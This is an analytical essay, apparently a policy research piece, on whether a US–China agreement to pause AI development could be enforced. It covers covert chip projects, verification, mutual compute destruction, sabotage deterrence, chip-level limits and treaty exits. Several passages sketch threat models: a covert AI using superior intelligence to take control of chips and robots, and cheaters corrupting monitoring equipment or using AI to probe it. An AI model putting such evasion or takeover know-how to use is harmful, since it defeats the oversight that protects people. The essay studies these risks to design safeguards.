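Gan presents the model as a test that Plan A has to pass, but the example differs from Plan A's pause of 2035 to 2040 in two important ways. First, the example assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which makes the model too pessimistic. That rate is close to Plan A's in the early 2030s, which is about fivefold, but from 2034 the plan has compute growing only about 1.3-fold to twofold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude).

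If the window again starts at 12 months and nothing else changes, growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year moves the last date when cooperation is workable from month 18.9 to about month 50. It would be about month 34 at the fastest of these rates and month 95 at the slowest. But by 2035 the United States and China would be closer to equal, because they would share their research and China would have narrowed the gap in compute. If they were equal and a 12-month lead were decisive, cooperation would be workable until about month 32. Cutting the cost of monitoring by about 40% would extend that to the full five years.

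The other, more serious difference is when the pause happens. In the example, AI is paused at the start of takeoff, when it has just automated machine-learning engineering. Under Plan A, it is paused at the end, when AI matches top human experts and, in Gan's model, makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. A gap as large as the one in the main example would then close in about three months instead of 12, even before compute grew further. That is less than half the critical window, so the threat to restart research would not support an agreement even on the first day.

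Plan A therefore needs a stronger deterrent than the one in the model. AI Futures Project says it proposed letting each country destroy the other's compute because unused chips could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A pause near the start of takeoff would leave much more time to respond, but the countries would have weaker AI to help with safety research.

### How much the window depends on other assumptions

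In the main example, Gan stipulates that a breakout succeeds when the follower overtakes the halted leader. This is a weak test of dominance. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower gets ahead. But it then has nobody to copy and its own research is much slower than the leader's, so the leader still completes takeoff first, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example by sabotaging the leader's data centres. If success instead means completing takeoff first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating in this calibration, and the 18.9-month limit no longer applies to it.

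Another weakness is that the monitoring in the model deters cheating but doesn't make it likely to fail. At the minimum level, a breakout still has a 68% chance of success. A cautious government might want that chance to be at most 10%. At the start of the pause, this would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would have a 51% chance of success. Both would accept the 10% limit only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. Without that limit, a government would be relying on its rival to weigh the payoffs as the model does, and one misjudgement could do it great harm.

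In the model, every finding of a breach is also true and public. In practice, satellite images or irregular power use might suggest a breach without proving one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists ambiguous findings and working out who is responsible among the unsolved problems. If half of all real findings were too ambiguous to justify restarting research, the countries would need twice as much monitoring to get the same deterrence. This would have the same effect as doubling the cost of monitoring, so the agreement in the main example could never start. The model leaves out false alarms, which might lead a country to restart research when its rival had done nothing wrong.

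More inspectors would not necessarily raise the rate of findings either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a rational cheater chooses the part of the system where it is least likely to be caught, so the overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting one there. Extra spending on satellites would barely raise m if the easiest way to cheat was to misreport what declared chips were doing.

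The model treats each round of decisions separately. If the countries expected to renew the agreement many times, both would have more to lose by cheating, and cooperation might last longer. The model also assumes that the follower uses its entire normal research programme to advance in secret, which would be hard to hide while inspectors were auditing its data centres. A project limited to undeclared chips would probably need longer to catch up, but inspectors might also need longer to find it.

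## How far a secret project could get with hidden computing

To cheat without using its declared data centres, a country would need chips that inspectors had never found. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, using sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to trace those outside the giant data centres. A single secret project would probably not get all of the remaining 1.5%. The group's median estimate for a competent Chinese project is about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 0.1% to 1.4%. These figures assume that China starts the project a year before the deal and that American officials carry out Plan A's checks well.

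Epoch AI has so far used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace the owners of all but around a million chips, or 5% (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Governments should do better than researchers, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors.

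Chip smuggling is a reason for caution about the 98.5% figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's compute. If China has 12% of the world's compute, as RAND estimated in 2025, the smuggled chips are about 4% of the world total, or eight times what AI Futures Project expects a covert project to divert. The comparison exaggerates the risk, because smugglers faced nothing like Plan A's joint inspections, and the Chinese government would help find the chips unless it planned to cheat.

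### Why a small project would be slow

In Plan A's scenario, the hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, six times as many as the Horinger data centre has today. But the world has about 200 million by then, and roughly half of them do AI research. The project therefore has 1/200 of the compute that legal research uses. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, then:

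relative speed = √(0.5 million ÷ 100 million) = 0.071

This is about one fourteenth of the speed at which AI would advance if all 100 million chips worked on making it more capable.

A takeoff can be short because developers can run huge numbers of AI researchers and give them enough chips for their experiments. A hidden project with the same software as the legal developers but 1/200 of their chips could run only 1/200 as many researchers and experiments. Because compute has diminishing returns, the project would progress 14 times slower rather than 200 times slower. In a year, it would make as much progress as the legal developers could make in 26 days at full speed.

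The table applies the same rule to other shares of the world's compute, always assuming that half of the total is used for research. The last column shows how long the project would need for a takeoff that takes 18 months at full speed.

| Hidden share of world compute | Times slower than full speed | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end of the range) | 22 | 34 years |
| 0.25% (Plan A's scenario) | 14 | 21 years |
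| 0.5% (median estimate) | 10 | 15 years |
| 1.4% (high end of the range) | 6 | 9 years |

The scenario's project is half the size of the median estimate, which makes it a fairly favourable case for the agreement. Still, most of these times fit AI Futures Project's conclusion, which Astral Codex Ten gives as "somewhere north of a decade".

The hidden project could be even slower. Gan's 18 months assumes that compute doubles every six months, but a hidden project could not easily add chips once every new chip went from the factory to a monitored site. With a fixed number of chips, Gan's equations give a takeoff of about 32 months at full speed and 37 years for the scenario's project, whose chips would probably wear out long before then.

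However, the table compares the project with all the world's legal research. If one developer with a fifth of that compute could complete takeoff in 18 months, the scenario's project would need nine and a half years, not 21. The result also depends on how much compute speeds up research. If speed rose only with the 0.3 power of compute, the project would be five times slower than full speed and need about seven years. Under AI Futures Project's rule, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, so the project would be 41 times slower than full speed.

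### What could make a hidden project faster

The calculation so far leaves out outside help, but the hidden project could copy legal research. A co-author of Plan A estimates that, under open research, it could use 38% of the legal developers' progress. The estimate gives equal weight to progress from algorithms and data, 67% of which would leak, and progress from training compute, only 10% of which would leak, since the project could benefit from it only by stealing model weights.

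The last column below adds this copying to the project's own research. It assumes that the agreement limits legal developers to a tenth of full speed, roughly in line with Plan A's aim of spreading a year of development over a decade.

| Rule for legal research | Progress a covert project could use | Safety information that reaches the public | Hidden project's speed, as a share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
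| Developers publish all algorithms and training code | 38% | 90% | 10.9% |
| Isolated auditors publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% | 9.5% |
| Isolated auditors publish almost nothing | 7% | 0% | 7.8% |

With open research, the hidden project would move slightly faster than the legal developers, who move at 10% speed. It would start behind and gain on them very slowly, but an agreement that slows legal research this much leaves little margin. Plan A's restrictions on new algorithms would reduce the leak. If training compute accounted for four fifths of progress, the leak under open research would fall from 38% to about 21%, and the hidden project would again be slower than the legal developers.

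When legal developers pause altogether, the hidden project has nothing new to copy, but any progress it makes by itself narrows the gap with them or extends its lead. At one fourteenth of full speed, it would progress as far in five years as the legal developers could in just over four months. At the start of takeoff, that would cover only about 6% of the distance to AI that surpasses human scientists, according to Gan's equations.

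Plan A starts its pause much later, when superintelligence is only two months away on its default trajectory. If that estimate is for research with 100 million H100-equivalents, a hidden project with equally good AI would need about 28 months, less than half of the planned pause. Under AI Futures Project's own rule about compute, it would need almost seven years and would finish after the pause ended.

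The project would first need expert-level AI, which would take a very long time to build with its own chips. Stealing the weights of a legal model would remove that delay, so Plan A depends heavily on developers keeping their weights secure. AI Futures Project's estimate of more than a decade is for a project that develops its own AI from what was available when the deal began, so it is of little use for predicting how long a project would take if it stole an expert-level model in 2035.

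Members of the group reply that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres would make them very confident that no covert project existed. They are less sure without those inventions, but still think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size. One member puts the chance of such lie detectors being developed at about two thirds if AI stays at the level of top experts.

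Training also needs less compute over time. If training efficiency tripled every year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in less than five years 500,000 H100-equivalents could do training that now takes 100 million. But much of that improvement may depend on growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that efficiency would improve by 9% a year if compute stopped growing, and at that rate the same change would take about 60 years.

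Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other won't be able to make a deal, because anyone could be hiding a few such machines. Some critics of Plan A fear that published research could suddenly make this possible by revealing a fundamentally more efficient way of learning. The square-root comparison would then not show what a small project could do.

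### What inspectors could check

Chip records are the most useful evidence for finding hidden computing under a compute agreement, because TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If that works, inspectors would mainly need to search for hidden chips when the agreement begins.

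*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. In principle, chips could report their own locations, but this would require tamper-resistant hardware. Inspectors could already visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

Finding out what the chips are doing without exposing commercial secrets is harder. Scher and Thiergart describe secure processors that engineers might develop and add to existing chips in under two years, but judge that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research first. A more optimistic estimate, in Astral Codex Ten, is that the monitoring equipment for Plan A will take one or two years. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that would use mostly off-the-shelf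 parts and keep confidential data inside the building. The design is still a proposal, and its designers want critics to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments need not wait for such equipment. They propose giving inspectors broad access to AI companies to examine digital records and hardware and question staff, as inspectors of banks and nuclear plants do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment. Broad access would make it very difficult to train a forbidden model at a declared site, but would not by itself reveal an undeclared one. It would also expose the secrets that governments have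 refused inspections to protect in the past.

Kokotajlo has suggested that verification might add only 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview with 80,000 Hours. This is far less than in Gan's main example, where monitoring costs each country slightly more than developing AI does. If Kokotajlo is right, countries could afford much more monitoring than the example allows, although his figure doesn't cover the search for hidden chips.

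Intelligence agencies would have to do much of that search. Satellites can find large data centres without the other country's permission. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most sites above this size if nobody tried to hide them. They cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

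The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that American agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI compute without foreign cooperation, which suggests this work is unfinished.

People are another source of evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology, to work well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* lists 28 promising ways to check compliance with limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects. A secret AI project would need skilled researchers, whose disappearance from public work might attract attention. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret despite its huge staff, so governments cannot rely on someone coming forward.

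### The limits that inspectors would enforce

The satellite test became reliable at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is 625 times the monitoring threshold of 16 in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. The table shows how quickly each number of chips, running at full rated speed, could reach the treaty's training limits. In practice, the chips might take two or three times as long.

| Limit on a training run | Rule | Time for 16 H100s | Time for 10,000 H100s |
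|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | New training above this needs approval and monitoring | 4 days | 8 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models above this | 37 days | 84 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training above this | 1 year | 14 hours |

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous, and setting the limits too high could be disastrous. The parties could change the limits later. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with higher limits of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

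A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could far exceed the treaty's ceiling. Running at 40% of its rated speed for a year, it could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations, about 60 times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. The treaty therefore depends much more on chip records, informants and its ban on research than on satellites. But automating AI research would take much more than training one forbidden model, and a cheater would have to do it without published algorithms or a legal expert-level model to steal.

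Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification do. As training requires less computing power, a dangerous project needs fewer chips and can use a smaller site, which is harder to tell apart from an ordinary building. Inspectors can keep monitoring known chips one by one, even if each becomes more useful to a cheater. In the eight proposals for agreements or verification that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, finding hidden chips gets less attention than preventing the misuse of known ones.

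### The chance of success

A covert project has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at "less than 10%" in its scenario, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. A slow project has to stay hidden for longer. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would have a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years. If they had a 21% chance each year, a project that needed ten years would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding, even if discovery were the only thing that could stop it.

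The co-author who estimated the leaks puts the overall risk from covert projects under Plan A at around 20%. The lower figure applies only to the scenario, in which one Chinese project has a quarter of a per cent of the world's compute and faces a competent American government. The overall estimate also has to allow for larger projects, weaker enforcement and mistakes in the group's model. It includes cases in which a covert project forces the legal developers to abandon the slowdown because it is on course to overtake them.

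The United States could also cheat, and the co-author thinks it could divert a similar share of compute. If both countries tried, each with an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 19% chance that at least one succeeded. However, the co-author thinks that neither may try. If the chance of any attempt is only 50%, an overall risk of 20% means that an attempt would have a 40% chance of causing one of these outcomes, which would be much more worrying than the scenario's figure.

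In the example based on Gan's payoffs, a 10% or 20% chance of permanent victory would not tempt most governments to cheat. With a 20% chance, a government would comply if it valued next year's payoff at least 40% as much as this year's. If the chance of victory were 40%, it would have to value next year's payoff at least 53% as much, which a patient government still would. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt leads to a race that the cheater wants to avoid.

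### Other reasons to cheat

A reader of Plan A objected that China might gain from a covert project even if it never won, because slowing America "could be a goal in itself". The agreement would hold back American companies while China continued in secret. But China would get the same slowdown by signing and complying, so this is mainly a reason for China to sign. If the United States discovered the secret project, it might end the slowdown.

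A hidden project could be more attractive as insurance. A government that expected the deal to collapse for other reasons might want secret research ready for the race that followed. Showing that a hidden project would probably not overtake everyone while the deal lasted might not deter that government.

Another critic argues that Plan A makes a successful covert project more dangerous by allowing huge numbers of legal chips and robots. A small project that built the smartest AI in the world could use it to plan how to take control of some of those chips and robots. If countries had dismantled the chip industry instead, the project would have to build up its own computing and factories, which others would probably notice and could attack. The critic estimates a more than 70% chance that spies would uncover a covert project in that scenario.

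AI Futures Project replies that a hidden stock of chips matters less when everyone else has many more. A project with 100,000 chips would matter little strategically under Plan A, where legal developers would have hundreds of millions of chips and could use AI to defend themselves. If the world had shut down AI development, the same project might be ahead of everyone else, and a decade of better algorithms could bring it close to automating AI research.

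## What other parties can do after a breach or a withdrawal

The legal chips that would make a small hidden project less dangerous under Plan A would also speed up a race if the agreement ended. A country that withdraws openly, or takes over its own declared data centres, has far more compute than any hidden project could gather. The other parties would have to respond before it gained an irreversible advantage, and be willing to do so even though the response might ruin their own economies or start a war.

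### Resuming development

The other parties could restart their own AI research, which requires no attack or special technology. Gan's model relies entirely on the threat of this response, although the threat is credible only when a race would not be too dangerous.

AI Futures Project estimates that an international slowdown would have about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 6.7% a year. At that rate, Plan A's five-year pause would have a 29% chance of failing, and a halt meant to last 30 years would have an 88% chance. One Plan A co-author considers breakdown a bigger danger than covert projects and counts it as a reason to prefer Plan A to a complete halt. A slowdown that collapses may leave too little political support for another one, and if it stopped AI at a low level of capability, the safety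 research done in the meantime may not apply to later systems.

A collapse would also be more dangerous the longer compute had been growing. The table starts from the takeoff times implied by Davidson's growth figures in the Forethought essay. It adds a three-day delay before the complying country restarts, because that country needs time to notice the breach, decide what to do and move its chips back to research.

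| Year the deal ends | Takeoff if ten times the compute makes it five times as fast | Share covered by a three-day head start | Takeoff under the square-root rule | Share covered by a three-day head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| 2033 | 15 days | 21% | 37 days | 8% |
| 2040 | 14 hours | All of it | 4 days | 82% |

Restarting three days late would hardly matter in 2030, but by 2040 a country that did so would have lost, or nearly lost, under either rule. Resuming development is therefore a reasonable response early in a slowdown but a very poor one after a decade of building data centres.

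How much worse the faster race would be depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson points out that someone who already expects a 99% chance of extinction has little to lose from a takeoff a hundred times as fast. But if the risk would have been only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented a software intelligence explosion, the chips built during the slowdown could cause one.

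They would also change who was likely to win. Under Plan A, China would have all the published algorithms and a much larger share of the world's compute than it has now. Davidson worries that this, combined with China's industrial strength, could leave it dominant if the deal broke down, though he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this risk. A contributor to the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan proposes slowing progress mainly by restricting the supply of chips, and estimates that this could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Restricting supply would also leave fewer chips for a renewed race.

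### Destroying each other's chips

To deal with the accumulated chips, AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", with new American data centres built in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. The United States could not defend its sites against China's army, but its staff could destroy the chips as they left, so China would not get working chips by seizing the buildings. The Chinese sites would be equally exposed to the United States. The chips would also stop working unless they received regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country.

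One of the plan's co-authors argues that putting the data centres further from the rival would be more dangerous. The two countries might fight over the sites, one country might hold them, or both might decide they would lose too much by destroying them. With the sites so close to the rival, the most likely outcome is that the owner destroys its own chips and no bombing takes place. Each country would then fall back on an agreed reserve of stored chips, sized to restore roughly the balance of power from before the deal.

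Davidson doubts that the data centres could be destroyed fast enough. Inspectors might need several days to confirm a violation, and by then the takeoff could be over. A careful cheater would first corrupt the monitoring equipment and disable the shutdown mechanism, then keep copying its model weights and research to another site. Even if its rival destroyed the data centres halfway through the takeoff, the cheater would have better AI in the race to rebuild. It might also use millions of expert-level AI systems to search the monitoring equipment for weaknesses. Davidson suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, and banning each country's armed forces from the region around its own data centres.

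His greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence keeps a country from attacking because its rival would strike back. Likewise, fear that the United States would destroy Chinese data centres would keep China from destroying American ones. If the United States broke the agreement, that fear would discourage China from responding, but the plan needs China to respond.

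The destruction would also have to extend well beyond data centres. If the chip factories survived, the cheater could quickly replace its chips, and if its robots survived, they could quickly rebuild the factories. Plan A therefore puts new factories and robots in zones that the other country can destroy. By 2040 these would make up most of the physical economy, so a president would have to accept the loss of most of the country's industry to stop a takeoff that might not be dangerous. Davidson notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure against destroying an economy would be far greater.

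Destruction would hurt China more than the United States. In Plan A's scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of the reserves and China has 8%. Destruction would therefore raise the American advantage over China from less than 2:1 to 10:1. China would be giving up its best chance in a race to punish an American breach, so its threat seems less credible than the American one.

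Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation, in case governments would hesitate. This would make the threat faster and more credible, but it would also make false alarms much more dangerous. Suppose such a system assessed compliance once a day and wrongly found a violation once in 10,000 assessments. Over ten years, it would have a 31% chance of destroying both economies because of a false alarm.

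A critic of Plan A also objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. The critic doubts that either country would put its economy at the other's mercy on those terms. AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that open research and the threat of destruction would still be considerably better than the present situation.

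The critic also argued that a country might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China could decide that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did and that it would gain by destroying both countries' chips. Given the reserve figures, the United States might see a similar opportunity. It would also be unclear when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it, but a dangerous takeoff might be visible only to experts who disagree with one another.

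### Sabotage before a rival succeeds

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which does not require an agreement. If one country makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers because such projects are easy to sabotage.

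Sabotage avoids the problem of having to punish a country after it has won. It would also work against a country that withdraws openly, because its data centres would be large and in known locations. It could not stop a hidden project until someone found it, but such a project would probably be slow.

The economist Thomas Schelling's problem of surprise attack also applies here. In that problem, each side has a reason to strike first because it fears that the other will. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes the same spiral between two countries that each suspect the other of being close to superintelligence and expect an attack if their own progress becomes known.

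A country can misjudge its rival in either direction. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead and attack for no reason. Or it might miss a new model architecture and respond too late. The second mistake could be so harmful that a government would act on weak evidence. Suppose sabotage is certain to work but leads to escalation that does harm E, while a successful breakout by the rival does harm L. Sabotage is then the better choice when the probability of a real breakout is above E ÷ L. If L is 20 times E, the threshold is 5%, and 19 out of 20 attacks made at that threshold would hit a rival that was not breaking out.

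Arnold gives several reasons to expect poor evidence. Spies can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from algorithms, architectures and more efficient use of data. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. Research is spread over many laboratories and sites, and a sudden advance could be complete before analysts understood it. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its technology, so trying to get better evidence could raise tensions.

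Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this, and want countries to learn to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services, build data centres away from cities, and eventually use AI to help with verification. Arnold replies that such AI tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Inspections could help sooner. Choussat and Khoja want auditors to have broad access to AI companies now, and *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could probably verify compliance with rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

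A compute agreement would therefore make mistaken sabotage less likely. A government could ask whether a large training run exceeds an agreed limit, rather than having to guess whether it is a bid for dominance, and could demand an explanation before attacking. But demanding an explanation takes time, and very little time may be left late in takeoff.

### Limits built into chips

Governments would have less need to react quickly if the chips themselves prevented violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a secure processor to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The processor could report how the chip had been used and block certain computations, such as a training run above an agreed size that had not passed safety checks.

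Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all the main parties. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and the chips would lock down unless they received a new set or an extension. A country that left the agreement would have to find a way around the limits on its existing chips or manufacture new chips without the secure processor, which would give the others time to respond. None of the other responses slows open withdrawal in this way.

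Aarne and Petrie compare this with an agreement that uses the processors only to verify compliance. Under such an agreement, a country could break the rules on all its chips at once, and its rivals would have to respond by other means. The agreement would be unstable if leaders thought even a short breach could be decisive. But if the checks ran almost in real time, a cheater would have to gain a decisive advantage very quickly, perhaps within hours. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find that particularly plausible.

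A takeoff too fast for other countries to respond to would be more plausible late in Plan A. If compute had grown 10,000-fold and AI Futures Project's rule were right, takeoff would take 14 hours. Even if checks detected a breach in near real time, other countries would have only hours to agree on a response and carry it out. Checks alone look adequate when takeoff would last months, but limits that work automatically become more valuable as the stock of chips grows.

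Automatic limits could also fail in a particularly dangerous way if a country secretly discovered a software flaw that unlocked millions of its own chips while everyone else's stayed locked. It could then shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign the next update. Letting a smaller group of parties extend the existing rules would prevent that shutdown, but the rivals would still be bound by rules the cheater had escaped. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think verification would usually be more stable, provided the risks are manageable while the checks work. Under verification, a country that detected a breach could immediately abandon the limits and catch up.

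They use a simple model to show how much this matters. If both countries comply, each gets a payoff of 1. Winning a race is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. An agreement is stable when:

U × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first country to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, a country has a reason to cheat only if p is above 74%. If U is 2, the threshold falls to 56%, but raising d to 33% brings it back up to about 75%. Fast detection keeps p close to 50%, because both countries then start racing at almost the same time. A secret flaw in everyone else's chips could push p much higher.

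The formula also implies that nobody would gain by cheating if d were above 1 − 1 ÷ U, which is 33% when U is 1.5. Aarne and Petrie give this second threshold as 1 ÷ U, which would be 67% in the same example, but that does not follow from their own condition. Their model may also overstate stability, because a government would probably prefer defeat by another country to a catastrophe that destroyed both countries.

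Rivals would need to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie note suspicions that the National Security Agency had weakened two American encryption standards, and a government might fear that a foreign chip had been similarly weakened. They suggest designing the secure processor jointly, or putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a country secretly added 1,000 altered devices to production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Older chips without the processor would still need separate monitoring.

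Plan A's "continue" messages are a simpler form of hardware control that lets each country turn off the other's chips at its own discretion. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar veto as a less explosive version of MAIM. Shutting down chips is quick and, unlike bombing a data centre, reversible. A government might therefore be more willing to do it on uncertain evidence, and a mistaken shutdown would do far less lasting harm than a mistaken strike.

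### Trade penalties

Economic pressure is a less violent option, and governments have long experience with it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, Lawfare, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI if it would be left permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The proposal is about getting China to sign, but the United States could use similar pressure to punish a breach.

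Trade penalties would be too slow to stop a breakout already under way, because the cheater would keep the chips it had. Suppose a country's compute would otherwise double every six months, and its suppliers cut off all new chips. After one month, it would have 11% less compute than without the cutoff, and under the square-root rule its research would be about 6% slower. After three months, its research would be 16% slower. The cutoff could matter in a takeoff lasting years but would make almost no difference in one lasting two weeks.

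It is also doubtful that a threat to impose such penalties would be credible. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, December 2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was already changing American policy on chip exports. *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (Feng, August 2026) reported that neither tariffs nor export controls were working very well. A month later, the United States and China agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, begin a dialogue on AI and extend their trade truce by two months, according to *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (The National, 2026). A government that is already trying to avoid a trade war may hesitate to risk one because of an ambiguous inspection report.

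However, trade penalties are much safer than sabotage, and a government can increase them gradually. They suit violations that are serious but not urgent, such as refusing an inspection or failing to account for a shipment of chips. They would also give the parties a way to respond to a dispute before they considered destroying each other's data centres. The critic found that Plan A lacked this kind of intermediate response.

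### Planned exits

Specifying in advance how an agreement will end might prevent some withdrawals. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies the conditions for deciding that its purpose has been achieved and the whole treaty should end. Their exit clauses mostly cover cases where one country wants to leave early.

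Finke considers an agreement in which China and the members of NATO would limit training compute, raising the limit in steps as AI became safer to develop. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw early with four months' notice.

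Raising the limit in steps should make parties less likely to leave or cheat. A country that expects to resume development legally next year has less reason to leave now, and each step would use up some of the progress that a cheater could otherwise make all at once. But if the limit rose after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit in place could cause one. A council of experts could better judge when to raise the limit, but governments might not accept its view of the risks.

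The fixed end date is more likely to hasten a race. Finke's proposed agreement ends on that date unless the parties agree to continue it, and Finke acknowledges that developers who expected it to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up. Governments would also have less to lose by cheating as the date approached. If the agreement instead continued until the parties agreed to relax it, there would be no date to prepare for, but a single country could then block any relaxation, and some governments might refuse to sign on those terms.

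A right to withdraw has mixed effects too. It makes signing less risky, and a government that can leave legally has less reason to cheat in secret. But treaties that allow withdrawal after an "extraordinary event" usually let each country decide what counts as one. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003, though many other members still do not recognise its withdrawal.

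Finke would include a withdrawal clause only if some country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing leading AI. Otherwise, Finke would leave it out, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is weak support, because any party could end it after about 14 years by giving two years' notice, and Japan did. Leaving out the clause also might not prevent withdrawal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a country to leave after certain fundamental and unforeseen changes, and Finke thinks an outside country catching up could be one of them.

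The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. It is meant to let the parties stay ahead of an outsider that has just acquired enough chips. If a party withdrew, the notice would also let the others prepare to resume research on the day it left. But a government planning a breakout could announce its withdrawal and start training immediately. Limits built into chips could prevent this if they stayed in force throughout the notice period. Without them, the other parties would have to rely on the departing country's promise to wait.

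## Agreements among more than two parties

The models of cheating discussed so far involve two countries. A real compute agreement would also depend on the countries that make chips, the countries that host data centres and the companies that own them, and any of these could break it. If each of n parties has a chance p of a breach in a given year, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one breach is:

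1 − (1 − p)^n

Five parties with a 3% chance each give 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14% a year.

| Parties, each with a 3% yearly chance of breach | At least one breach in a year | At least one breach in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 46% |
| 5 | 14% | 78% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |

AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown would have about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading within ten years, which is close to the figure for two parties. If three more parties joined and were as unreliable as the first two, the agreement would have about a one in five chance of lasting ten years without a breach.

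### How one party's breach affects the others

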